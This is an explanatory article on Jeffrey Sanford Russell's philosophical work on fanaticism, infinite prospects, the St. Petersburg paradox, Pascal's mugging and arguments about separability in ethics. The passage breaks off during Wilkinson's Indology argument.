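# Jeffrey Sanford Russell on fanaticism, infinite ethics and longtermism

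## Who Russell is, and the problem of tiny chances of vast value

Jeffrey Sanford Russell is a philosopher at the University of Southern California (USC). He works on decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and on the branch of ethics that ranks whole states of the world as better or worse. Much of his recent work concerns fanaticism, the view that one should give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a vast good. People are usually right to make small sacrifices to avoid small risks of something terrible, but the reasoning behind those sacrifices has no obvious stopping point, and following it far enough leads to fanaticism. Philosophers disagree about whether that conclusion is a mistake or a surprising truth. Russell has mostly contributed impossibility proofs, which show that principles about risk and value that each look obvious contradict one another.

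### From metaphysics to large numbers

Russell's early work was far from this topic. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Jeffrey Sanford Russell* begins in 2008 with a paper on "gunk", philosophers' term for stuff in which every part has smaller parts. He spent the next decade on metaphysics and logic, writing about possible worlds (the subject of his 2011 dissertation at New York University), where objects could be located, and how parts make up wholes.

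The turn came around 2020. That year he published a paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* on preferences among gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. By spring 2021, Russell described himself on his website as working on problems in decision theory and ethics "involving large and infinite numbers". He and Yoaav Isaacs also have a paper from that year on the St. Petersburg gamble and related gambles. When the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves introduced him to an audience in June 2022, she described formal ethics as his newest interest and said that he headed a grant for a project called "Big Decisions". He was then an associate professor. USC Dornsife's *Full-Time Faculty* page now lists him as Professor of Philosophy.

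Russell had a limited connection with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre that studied how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. The institute included one of his papers in its working paper series and invited him to give the 2022 Parfit Memorial Lecture, which honours the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. He also thanks the institute's work-in-progress group for comments on the paper. These links don't amount to a post, and the list of publications in the institute's *History of GPI*, which uses symbols to mark staff and research affiliates, has neither symbol by his name. The institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

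The working paper became *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023), which contains his fullest statement of the problem. He wrote it with a grant from Longview Philanthropy and comments from the Big Decisions working group.

### Prospects, utility and dominance

An outcome is one way things could turn out. A prospect is an option whose outcome is uncertain, with a probability for each possible outcome. For example, a rescue that will save ten people in good weather and nobody in bad weather, each equally likely, is a prospect with two outcomes.

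The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If value is the number of people saved, the rescue has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value therefore prefers the rescue to saving four people for sure.

Utility is the number that goes into this sum when someone weighs risks, and it need not equal the number of lives. Suppose it is the square root of the number of lives. Saving ten people then has a utility of about 3.16, so a 50% chance of saving them has an expected utility of 1.58. Saving four for sure has a utility of 2, so the safe option is now better. In the Parfit lecture *Problems for Impartiality*, Russell (2022) describes the standard way of making decisions as assigning utilities to outcomes according to how good or bad they are, then weighing them by how probable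 each outcome is. He warns that doubt about whether a benefit will arrive belongs in the probabilities, and that anyone who also lowers the utilities because of it has counted the same doubt twice.

Some comparisons need no utilities at all. Take a fair coin and these prospects, where the numbers are people saved:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
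| A with the sides of the coin swapped | 1 | 3 |

A saves more people than B however the coin lands. Statewise Dominance is the principle that a prospect is better than another if it is sure to turn out better, so A is better than B. This principle does not rank A against C, because on tails C saves two people and A saves only one. But swapping A's outcomes for heads and tails gives the prospect in the last row, which saves more people than C however the coin lands. Stochastic Dominance is the principle that a prospect is better than another if it has the same outcome probabilities as some prospect that is sure to turn out better than the other. A has the same outcome probabilities as the prospect in the last row, so A is better than C too.

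Russell finds it hard to see what anyone who rejects Statewise Dominance could be doing when they compare prospects. The purpose of choosing the better prospect is to get a better outcome, and in the cases this principle covers, the chooser already knows which option delivers one. Stochastic Dominance requires the further assumption that prospects with the same outcome probabilities (he calls them stochastically equivalent) are equally good. Anyone who denies this about coin flips has to say that it matters morally which flips decide the result.

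He allows a possible exception. An ideally sharp dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point on a board. A prospect that spares a child from malaria if the dart hits one chosen point, and otherwise does nothing, is stochastically equivalent to a prospect that does nothing in any case, yet it may well be better. This is a reason to be careful about events of probability zero, though it has little bearing on coins. Decision theorists who reject other parts of the standard theory generally keep Stochastic Dominance, and Russell assumes it in most of what he goes on to prove.

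Dominance alone, though, cannot decide between a safe benefit and a long shot at a bigger one, because the long shot usually turns out worse and occasionally much better. Rearranging the probabilities does not change that.

### What Fanaticism is

Russell opens with the everyday case of Kayla, who has a minor cough. It is very likely her seasonal allergies, but there is a small chance that it is COVID-19, and her grandfather will be at her mother's birthday celebration. She stays home, and her mother is deeply disappointed, probably for nothing. Kayla may still have chosen well, because giving her grandfather a deadly disease would be much worse than disappointing her mother. If it would be a thousand times worse, then by expected value she should stay home whenever her chance of infecting him is greater than one in a thousand.

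Russell takes an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It concerns existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Russell reports that on Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate, cutting this risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. If N lives are at stake, such a cut saves N ÷ 10^24 lives in expectation, so N must exceed 10^29 for the expected number saved to exceed 100,000.

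The figures in the paper Russell cites for the comparison, Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*, support it, though the comparison itself does not appear there. Bostrom puts about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, and supposes that each could sustain 10^10 people. That makes 10^23 people alive at once. If each lives for a century, 10^29 lives take a million centuries, or 100 million years. At Bostrom's rounded rate of ten trillion lives a second, they take over 300 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the first billion years of settlement would supply the required number between three and ten times over. All of this supposes that a humanity which avoids catastrophe goes on to fill the supercluster. Bostrom's paper also contains the figure 10^29, as his estimate of the potential lives lost with *each second* of delay if future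 people are minds running on computers, which is not his conservative assumption.

Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they can be expected to produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of reaching the stars sooner. He calculated that reducing this risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, so he ranked reducing it as their priorities "number one, two, three and four".

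A percentage point is a lot of probability, however. At one part in 10^24 the sacrifice is all but certain to achieve nothing, and 100,000 people whom someone could have saved are dead. Russell says that this seems fanatical, a word he takes from a later paper of Bostrom's. He then states the general thesis:

- **Positive Fanaticism:** for any finite good and any non-zero probability, some larger finite good at that probability is better than the first good for certain.
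- **Negative Fanaticism:** for any finite loss and any non-zero probability, there is some finite loss such that suffering the first for certain is better than facing the second at that probability.

Bostrom's case belongs with the positive thesis because it involves a sacrifice for a chance of a great gain. Kayla gives something up to avoid a chance of a great loss, so her case is closer to the negative thesis, although the odds she faces are not nearly small enough to count as fanatical. Russell thinks it natural to accept or reject the two theses together, because a world that could contain vast happy populations could also contain vast suffering ones. But someone could consistently accept only the negative thesis if they thought there was a limit to how good things can get but no limit to how bad.

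The definition fixes the sure good and the probability first, so the size of the prize can depend on both. Suppose the sure good is 1,000 lives and the probability is one in a million. If value is the number of lives and options are ranked by expected value, the gamble is better than the sure good whenever the prize is more than a billion lives. At one in a trillion the prize has to be larger, but for every probability above zero some prize is large enough. The fanatic need not think that any single prize is worth choosing over the sure good at every probability.

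The definition includes only finite goods, so fanatical wagers differ from Pascal's, which offers an infinite prize such as an eternity in heaven. In 2003 Bostrom explicitly set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. Russell brings infinite cases back in because he thinks their paradoxes are evidence about what the basic principles of value can be like.

### Ways to reject it

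Fanaticism combines an idea about value with an idea about risk, and critics can dispute either. The first is that some things are extremely good, as a supercluster full of happy people might be. The second is that an absurdly small chance of something that good can be worth a large sacrifice.

Those who dispute the first say that value is bounded, perhaps because later lives count for less. At a discount of 1% a year, even an endless future with a steady population is worth only a hundred times its first year. Others accept that value can grow without limit but say that utility, the measure for weighing risks, is bounded. A third group discounts small probabilities, either treating them as zero once they are small enough or reducing them further than the evidence alone would warrant.

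Bounded utility is the least intuitive of these. For example, the utility of saving n people might be n ÷ (n + 1,000), which rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 people for sure then has a utility of 0.5, while a one-in-ten chance of saving any number of people has an expected utility below 0.1. The sure option is therefore better no matter how many people the gamble could save, so Fanaticism is false on this view.

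The ceiling on utility is what avoids Fanaticism here, and merely giving extra lives less and less weight would not be enough. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, saving 100 people for sure has a utility of 10. A one-in-a-thousand chance is then better only if it offers a utility above 10,000, which means more than 100 million lives. That is far more than the 100,000 lives plain expected value requires, but it is still finite, so the square-root view is as fanatical as the view it replaced. Russell makes the general point that many people who reject Bostrom's utilitarian starting point are still committed to Fanaticism.

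Bounded value and bounded utility can also be hard to tell apart. Separating them requires a scale for how much better one outcome is than another, and that scale can't be derived from how people trade off risks. Only some theories provide such a scale. Russell leaves the matter open, since the definition of Fanaticism depends only on which prospects are better than others.

### Longtermism

Longtermism, the view that doing the most good mainly means improving the very long-run future, is the main reason to think that somebody might act on these odds. In his lecture Russell quotes a summary by Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the view's leading defenders. They say that someone evaluating an action can often begin by ignoring its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, and use those effects only to break ties. The reasoning Russell sketches for this is that effects on people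 in the distant future weigh as heavily as the same effects on people now (this is Impartiality, which he later questions), and that there could be vastly more people in the distant future.

Hardly anyone has much chance of changing what happens to future people. Russell's practical example is a choice between preventing thousands of cases of malaria and very slightly reducing the risk of an extreme catastrophe from climate change, artificial intelligence or a pandemic. Money spent on malaria almost certainly does good. The case for spending it on catastrophic risk instead depends on multiplying a very small probability by a very large value, because the money will almost certainly make no difference.

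How much longtermists need Fanaticism depends on how small the probability is. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, treat reducing the risk of premature extinction as one way to affect the far future. If a government programme could cut that risk by a whole percentage point, supporting it would take no stranger reasoning than Kayla's. Someone who rejects Fanaticism might also accept odds of one in a million, because the thesis covers every non-zero probability and they might object only to smaller ones. Bostrom's trade, as Russell reports it, is much harder to accept without Fanaticism. A person with bounded utility could accept it only if their maximum utility were more than 10^24 times the utility of saving 100,000 people. Fanaticism also does not establish longtermism, since it guarantees only that some finite prize would justify the gamble, not that the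 future holds a prize that large.

Russell examines two arguments for Fanaticism and finds neither persuasive, but he answers "I don't know" to the question of whether the thesis is true.

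## Russell and Isaacs on gambles with no fair price, 2020 to 2021

Before Russell took up those arguments, he and Isaacs worked on a much older puzzle, the St. Petersburg paradox. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version in a letter in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, and the puzzle is named after the academy whose journal published his cousin Daniel's paper on it in 1738. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The prize doubles as its probability halves, so each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds $1 to the expected value. By expected value, then, the game is worth any finite fee, although the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4.

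In 1728 Gabriel Cramer suggested that the utility of money might be its square root, which makes the expected utility of this game finite. But a seller can restore the puzzle by raising the prizes so that their utility doubles each time. Much of the later debate has been about how to keep the fair price down. In *Infinite Prospects* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Russell and Isaacs argue that the real problem is that the gamble has no fair price for some people, not that its price is high.

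Their example is Lin, who values money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth the same to her. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected value. She also respects dominance, preferring any option that is sure to be at least as good as another and might be better.

Lin starts with truncated versions of the game, which pay nothing if heads has not come up within n flips. Their expected value is

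½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

A version of the game that stops after n flips is worth $n, so one that stops after a million flips is worth $1 million. The full game never pays less than any of these versions and sometimes pays more, so by dominance it is worth more than any finite price.

An infinite price is too high. Suppose Lin has something worth more to her than any finite sum, such as true love. The ticket is sure to pay a finite sum, so trading true love for it would leave her worse off however the coin landed. Everything she could offer is therefore worth either more or less than the ticket.

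A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and although nobody mints a coin of that value, somebody could. No new coin could match the St. Petersburg ticket, because her reasoning applies to any sure thing. It also applies to utilities, even in number systems with many sizes of infinity, so no theory that gives every prospect a utility can represent Lin's preferences. Russell and Isaacs admit that this may be a problem only for certain decision theorists, and that Lin could still be choosing perfectly sensibly.

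### The ticket swap

Lin manages to buy a ticket, which Russell and Isaacs call A. Someone in Long Beach then offers to swap it for ticket B, which is for the same game with a different coin, and to add $100. The trip there and back costs $50. Lin has three possible plans:

| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go and trade | B + $50 |
| Go and keep her ticket | A − $50 |

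The two tickets offer the same odds, so B with an extra $50 looks better to her than A, and she sets out. On the porch she checks her phone and learns that B's first heads came on the fourth flip, so it paid $16. Trading would now bring her $116, but A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home with A and without her $50. She would certainly have been $50 better off if she had stayed home.

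Lin would have turned back even if B had paid $16 million, because every possible result is finite, and she could have known that before she left.

Lin might foresee her change of mind and stay at home. But suppose the other ticket holder is coming to her, will tell her how A turned out, and will then offer B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept whatever A has paid. She now thinks B minus $100 is worse than A minus $50, so she will pay $50 to cancel the meeting, even though she could meet the visitor for free and refuse the trade. She could instead choose a plan at the outset and stick to it whatever she comes to prefer. Russell and Isaacs regard that as giving up, since decision theory would then guide only one very special decision.

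### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Lin's preferences before she learns something don't fit the preferences she is sure to have afterwards. Russell and Isaacs propose a rule against this, the Countable Sure Thing Principle. If you would prefer an option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. ("Countable" means that the answers can be put in a list, which is always possible when each has a positive probability.) Lin would prefer A whatever she learned about how B turned out, and B whatever she learned about how A turned out, so under the principle she should prefer each ticket to the other.

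The statistician Leonard Savage made the finite version of this principle a foundation of standard decision theory. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, quotes his example of a businessman considering buying property before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat were going to win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. It is hard to see why his reasoning should fail with infinitely many candidates.

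Russell and Isaacs give two main arguments for the countable version of Savage's principle, both adapted from standard arguments for the original. One concerns dominated plans, which are sure to turn out worse than some other available plan. Under idealised conditions, people who follow Savage's principle never choose a dominated plan, while people who break it sometimes do. The same is true of the countable version, except that the question has infinitely many possible answers. Such questions are normal. For example, someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything that might be there.

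Some philosophers reply that choosing a dominated plan is no sign of irrationality in infinite cases. In certain puzzles every available plan is worse than some other, so nobody could be blamed for choosing a dominated one. Lin doesn't have this excuse, because no plan dominates staying at home. Others compare a person at two times to two players in a game, who can each choose rationally and still do badly together. If they are right, the argument from dominated plans doesn't support Savage's principle either.

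The other argument is about information. Under the standard theory, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But before her trip, Lin would rather commit to the trade than let B's result guide her, so she would pay not to hear it. If a friend with the same beliefs and values has seen the result and may only advise her what to do, the friend will tell her to keep A. It seems she should listen, but by her own preferences she should ignore the advice and trade.

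Neither argument will persuade people who already reject Savage's principle. The best known is the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory allows a kind of risk aversion that the standard theory forbids. In one version, a gamble's value is its worst payout plus each possible improvement on that payout multiplied by the *square* of the probability of getting it. Suppose two options depend on the flip of a fair coin. Both pay $20 on tails. On heads, the safe option pays $10 and the risky one has a 60% chance of paying $20. After heads, the safe option is worth $10 and the risky one is worth 0.36 × 20 = $7.20. Before the flip, the safe option is worth 10 + 0.25 × 10 = $12.50. The risky one has an 80% chance of paying $20 overall, so it is worth 0.64 × 20 = $12.80. A person who chooses this way therefore prefers the risky option before the flip, even though they would prefer the safe one after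 heads and have no preference after tails.

That breaks Savage's principle, and therefore the countable principle, which also covers finite questions. Buchak accepts that more information is sometimes worse on this theory. Russell and Isaacs address the many decision theorists who do accept Savage's principle, and I think they succeed in shifting the burden to those theorists, who need a reason to accept the principle only for finite questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this kind of risk aversion wouldn't solve the problem of the St. Petersburg gamble anyway, because the problem returns with larger prizes.

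### Limitedness

If prospects with the same outcome probabilities are equally good, the countable principle amounts to what Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence. Under this principle, replacing the prizes in a lottery with others at least as good never makes the lottery worse, and makes it better if any prize with a positive probability improves. This holds even if there are infinitely many prizes, and even if the prizes are themselves lotteries.

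Lin's ticket cannot satisfy it. The ticket is worth more to her than any prize it could pay, so replacing every prize with a fresh ticket would improve every outcome. The new lottery must then be better than the original ticket. But it always pays a ticket, so it is just as good as one.

A gamble like this needs prizes that keep doubling in value, and Russell and Isaacs define doubling without assuming any scale of utility. For example, a trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park, relative to staying at home, if a coin flip between the aquarium and home is at least as good as a sure trip to the park. Limitedness is the condition that there is no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline.

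Bounded utility satisfies this condition. With the earlier bounded function, n ÷ (n + 1,000), saving one person has a utility of about 0.001. Doubling that nine times gives about 0.51, and a tenth doubling would exceed the upper bound of 1.

Limitedness is weaker than bounded utility, however, because it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Maggie, for example, finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for sure, and she considers the park only to break ties. No ordinary finite utilities fit these preferences, because a small enough chance of the aquarium would always be worth less than the park. Starting from a 10% chance of the park, she can double to 20%, 40% and 80%, then move up to some chance of the aquarium and double that until it nears certainty. Every such sequence ends, so she still satisfies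 Limitedness.

Russell therefore calls requiring bounded utility an overreaction to the St. Petersburg puzzle. The requirement follows only if we also assume the Archimedean axiom, under which nothing is infinitely better than anything else. He suspects that this axiom is a mathematical convenience. Without it, though, tiny probabilities can still justify large sacrifices. Maggie will give up the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium, and the same reasoning still supports Pascal's wager.

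### The Equivalence Theorem

The main result of *Infinite Prospects* connects these ideas. Russell and Isaacs assume that a person can compare any two prospects and that the comparisons are transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Under those assumptions, the following conditions are equivalent:

- The person's preferences satisfy Countable Independence.
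- It is possible to add ideal outcomes, like the sixth-of-a-dollar coin, until every prospect is worth exactly as much as some outcome, while keeping dominance and the finite version of Independence.
- The preferences satisfy Limitedness and the finite version of Independence.
- Lists of bounded numbers can represent the preferences, with earlier numbers taking absolute priority over later ones.

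The last condition comes from the representation theorem that Russell proved in his 2020 paper. Each outcome gets a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1. To rank two prospects, one compares the expected values of their first numbers, and moves to the second numbers only if the first values tie. For Maggie, the aquarium could be (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and home (0, 0). A 10% chance of the aquarium then has the expected list (0.1, 0), which ranks above the park because its first number is higher.

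The lists always have a first entry, so there can't be an endless series of goods each infinitely better than the last. The reverse is allowed, so someone could care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and don't try to make it intuitive, but they accept it because it follows from their argument.

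Fanaticism conflicts with all of this, and the proof takes two steps:

1. Take any finite good x₁. By Fanaticism with a probability of one half, there is a finite good x₂ such that a half chance of x₂, and otherwise nothing, is better than x₁ for sure. So x₂ is at least twice as good as x₁.
2. Do the same to x₂ to find x₃, then to x₃, and so on without end. Limitedness forbids such a sequence.

By the theorem, anyone who accepts Fanaticism and can compare all prospects must violate Countable Independence. The proof never uses a probability smaller than one half. The conflict arises because finite goods can keep getting better without limit, and the tiny probabilities follow from that. If a half chance of x₃ is better than x₂, and a half chance of x₂ is better than x₁, then the finite version of Independence implies that a quarter chance of x₃ is better than x₁. Further steps extend this to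 arbitrarily small probabilities of better goods.

### The authors' doubts

This looks like a strong case against Fanaticism, but Russell and Isaacs do not present it as settled. They write that they are "not sure what to think," because the preferences their principle forbids often seem perfectly reasonable.

One of their examples comes from the philosopher Vann McGee. If utility has a ceiling, a thousand years of utter happiness starting at some future date must add less to your utility than a Snickers bar today. Otherwise each later millennium would add at least as much as the bar, and the total would pass any ceiling. You should therefore trade the thousand years for the Snickers. McGee finds it implausible that you could be rationally required to do this. His argument assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of your future is like, but another example doesn't need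 this assumption. Methuselah says he prefers any chance of extra life above zero, however small, to a certain dollar, as long as it offers enough extra years. Russell and Isaacs agree that preferring the Snickers seems weird and that Methuselah's preferences seem fine.

Methuselah's preferences are fanatical about years of life, so he faces the same difficulties as Lin. He would trade any finite lifespan for a gamble that is certain to give him a finite lifespan, and he would pay to avoid information. Allowing utilities to be lists of numbers does not help him unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar.

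Russell and Isaacs are moved most by versions of these cases about impartially saving large numbers of people from harm. The same bounded function ranks saving 100,000 people for sure above a 99% chance of saving eight billion, since the sure option has a utility of 0.9901 and the gamble's is below 0.99. Any other bounded function leads to the same kind of ranking when the numbers are large enough. They find it even more troubling that the principle conflicts here with morality as well as prudence.

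Russell and Isaacs also give little weight to the opposing intuition that nobody should sacrifice a lot for a tiny chance of something huge, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, a group asked about saving 2,000 birds was willing to pay as much as a group asked about saving 20,000. So their case against preferences like Methuselah's rests on the arguments about plans and information, and they think it reasonable to be suspicious even of the resulting principles.

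In *Unbounded Utility* (2023), a dissertation that Russell helped to supervise, Goodsell lists Russell and Isaacs among those who endorse an upper limit on utility, though their stated position is more tentative. Goodsell instead keeps utility unbounded and changes the classical principles only as much as consistency requires.

### Planning for Pascal's mugging

People who do value things without limit also face a practical danger, which Bostrom illustrated with a story about a mugger. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a short manuscript in dialogue form. Pascal values his wallet at one unit of utility, the same as a day of happy life. A stranger claiming magical powers offered him 10¹⁸ happy days for the wallet. Pascal put the chance that the man was honest at 10⁻¹⁶, which made the offer worth 100 units, so he handed over the wallet.

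Pascal's friend Arnauld asks how he will deal with the next mugger. If Pascal could be sure of judging the evidence correctly, he should plan to accept every offer that looks worthwhile at the time. But he may misjudge the evidence, and when the probabilities are this small, a slight mistake can make a bad deal look good.

Arnauld begins with a simple model. Half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so whatever he guesses, the actual chance is on average about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger offers enough days for a 50% profit by Pascal's own estimate. If Pascal guesses high, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which is worth only about 0.75 units, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses low, the offer is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth about 7,500 units, so he should plan to accept. Pascal finds it bizarre that he should trust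 only the muggers who seem least trustworthy. Also, the correction for a high guess only halves the value of an offer, so he should still have accepted the original one.

In a more realistic model, Pascal is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a probability by a factor of ten. His estimates will still be too high on average, because the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value. Russell supposes that the true probability is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and that Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld concludes that Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, so he should refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one.

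That figure does not follow from the assumptions. Given an estimate of 10⁻¹², they put the expected probability at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is higher than the estimate because the few high possibilities dominate the average. In both models, Pascal should lower estimates above the average he expected beforehand and raise those below it. So a tendency to overestimate does not by itself justify lowering the estimate for every long shot.

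Neither model solves the theoretical problem for Pascal, because any correction is finite and a large enough prize will always outweigh it. Arnauld thinks the idea is more useful in charity, where donors might have to choose between malaria nets and a more speculative project. Nobody is inflating the prize to exploit them, but their estimates may still be biased, and they can plan for that before they see the numbers. To do so, they would need to know what sort of mistakes they tend to make in estimating both how much good the project would do and its chance of success.

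## Two arguments for Fanaticism and why Russell rejects them, 2021 to 2023

Lin's problems with her tickets count against Fanaticism, but Russell next took up two arguments for it. Both start from the idea that a choice should not depend on people it cannot affect.

### The distant galaxy

One argument comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. As Russell presents it, they suppose for simplicity that only the number of happy lives matters. They rely on the principle More is Better, under which a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. They also need Separability, which says that which of two prospects is better does not depend on distant things that are the same either way.

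Let X be a 99% chance of creating a million happy lives and Y a 1% chance of creating 1,000. X is better. Now suppose there is also a distant galaxy, B, that nobody here can affect. It holds 1,000 happy people in exactly the cases where X succeeds.

| Prospect | 99% | 1% |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 |
| X + B | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Y + B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By Separability, X + B is better than Y + B, so a 99% chance of saving about a million lives is better than saving 1,000 for sure. Anti-Timidity is the general principle that a slightly lower probability is worth accepting for a large enough increase in the number of lives.

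The same reasoning applies to further trades. If each trade lowers the remaining probability by 1%, 1,375 trades bring the chance of any lives below one in a million. Every trade is an improvement, so by transitivity the last gamble is better than the 1,000 certain lives. Since the trades can go on indefinitely, Fanaticism follows.

Anti-Timidity sounds plausible even without considering distant galaxies. Anyone who rejects Fanaticism, however, must refuse one of these trades no matter how many lives it adds. Beckstead and Thomas object that anyone who refuses must accept that which option is better here depends on events in an unreachable galaxy.

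Russell also gives a more direct proof, using Stochastic Dominance instead of More is Better. In an example with a ten-sided die, the safe option creates 1,000 lives, while the gamble creates 10,001 on a roll of ten and none otherwise. The distant galaxy holds 1,000 people on a roll of one, 2,000 on a two, and so on up to 9,000 on a nine, but nobody on a ten.

| Roll | 1 | 2 | … | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
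| Safe option + galaxy | 2,000 | 3,000 | … | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Gamble + galaxy | 1,000 | 2,000 | … | 9,000 | 10,001 |

Each row gives a one-in-ten chance of each total from 1,000 to 9,000. The remaining total is 10,000 in one row and 10,001 in the other, so the gamble with the galaxy is better by Stochastic Dominance. Separability implies that the gamble is also better without the galaxy. A die with a million sides gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,001 lives.

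### The bonus coin

But Russell is convinced the argument is unsound. He adapts a 2009 proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Goodsell had applied to populations. His version uses three lotteries for happy lives.

W is the St. Petersburg game with prizes in lives instead of dollars. X and Y also depend on a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates twice as many as W, minus one. Y does the same with heads and tails swapped.

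| Bonus coin, number of other flips | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a ½ chance of one life, a ¼ chance of three, a ⅛ chance of seven and so on. W has the same chances of two, four, eight and so on, which is one more life at each probability. So W is better than both X and Y by Stochastic Dominance.

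In X + W, lottery X takes place here and lottery W in the distant galaxy. Separability implies that W + W is better than X + W, because W is better than X, and that X + W is better than X + Y, because W is better than Y. So W + W is better than X + Y, but the two create the same number of lives however the coins land. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability and Stochastic Dominance can't both be true.

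Seidenfeld and his colleagues concluded that prospects with the same outcome probabilities can differ in value. Russell keeps Stochastic Dominance and gives up on the argument instead. (The exact definition of stochastic dominance has complications of its own, which he treats in a separate paper, *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*.)

Beckstead and Thomas anticipated part of this, writing that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable and that they were concerned about the dramatic ones that rejecting Fanaticism requires. Russell isn't sure what separates modest violations from dramatic ones. He grants that their particular cases might survive, but the choice between W and X already depends on whether another lottery is running in a distant galaxy. He finds that as bizarre as anything in their cases, so he thinks we should trust our intuitions about all of these cases less.

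### Repairing the argument, or saving Separability

The bonus-coin proof needs lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, but the die argument needs only ten. So defenders could assume only Simple Separability, which is limited to prospects with finitely many outcomes. It is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and still leads to Fanaticism.

It is hard to find a reason to believe Simple Separability that isn't also a reason to believe the full principle. If distant events are irrelevant because they are the same whichever option we choose, they should be irrelevant however many forms they might take. Russell leaves open whether Simple Separability is true.

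The alternative is to keep full Separability and deny that only the number of lives matters. Both proofs assume that lives can move between galaxies without changing the value of the whole. Russell replaces this with a weaker assumption, Compensation, under which a large enough gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Separability, Stochastic Dominance and Compensation still can't all be true, so someone who keeps the first two must drop Compensation.

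His model of such a view gives each galaxy its own bounded utility and adds the two together. If each galaxy has the earlier bounded function, n ÷ (n + 1,000), then 1,000 people here and 9,000 there have a total utility of 0.5 + 0.9. Losing everyone here would lower the total by 0.5, while adding any number of people there would raise it by less than 0.1. Separability holds because the distant galaxy adds the same amount to the expected utility of either option. The contradiction disappears because two lives in each galaxy are now slightly better than one here and three there. Fanaticism is false on this view because the total can never reach 2.

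This is a strange way to value people. Ten thousand people in one galaxy have a utility of 0.91, while 5,000 in each of two galaxies have 1.67, so moving half of them would be an enormous improvement even if nobody's life got better. But Russell proves that, given modest further assumptions, Separability and Stochastic Dominance together imply that Fanaticism is false. So a principle that seemed to support Fanaticism refutes it when applied without restriction.

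### The Indology argument

The other argument appeared in a journal in 2022. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, builds on an old objection to judging populations by their average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so prospective parents would need to study Egyptology. Wilkinson argues that people who reject Fanaticism have a similar problem with the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know even less. The argument has three steps:

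1. **A known past makes no difference.** Adding the same fixed outcome to two prospects never changes which is better. This is Background Independence. It is weaker than Separability because the background involves no uncertainty.
2. **An uncertain past can make a difference.** If Fanaticism is false, there is a gamble that is no better than some safe option. But for a suitable uncertain background, independent of both, the gamble plus the background stochastically dominates the safe option plus the background.
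3. **Research would reverse the verdict.** Suppose that years of work could establish exactly how much happiness and suffering the Indus Valley contained. Whatever the answer, by Background Independence the gamble would then be no better than the safe option. Yet before the research it is better.

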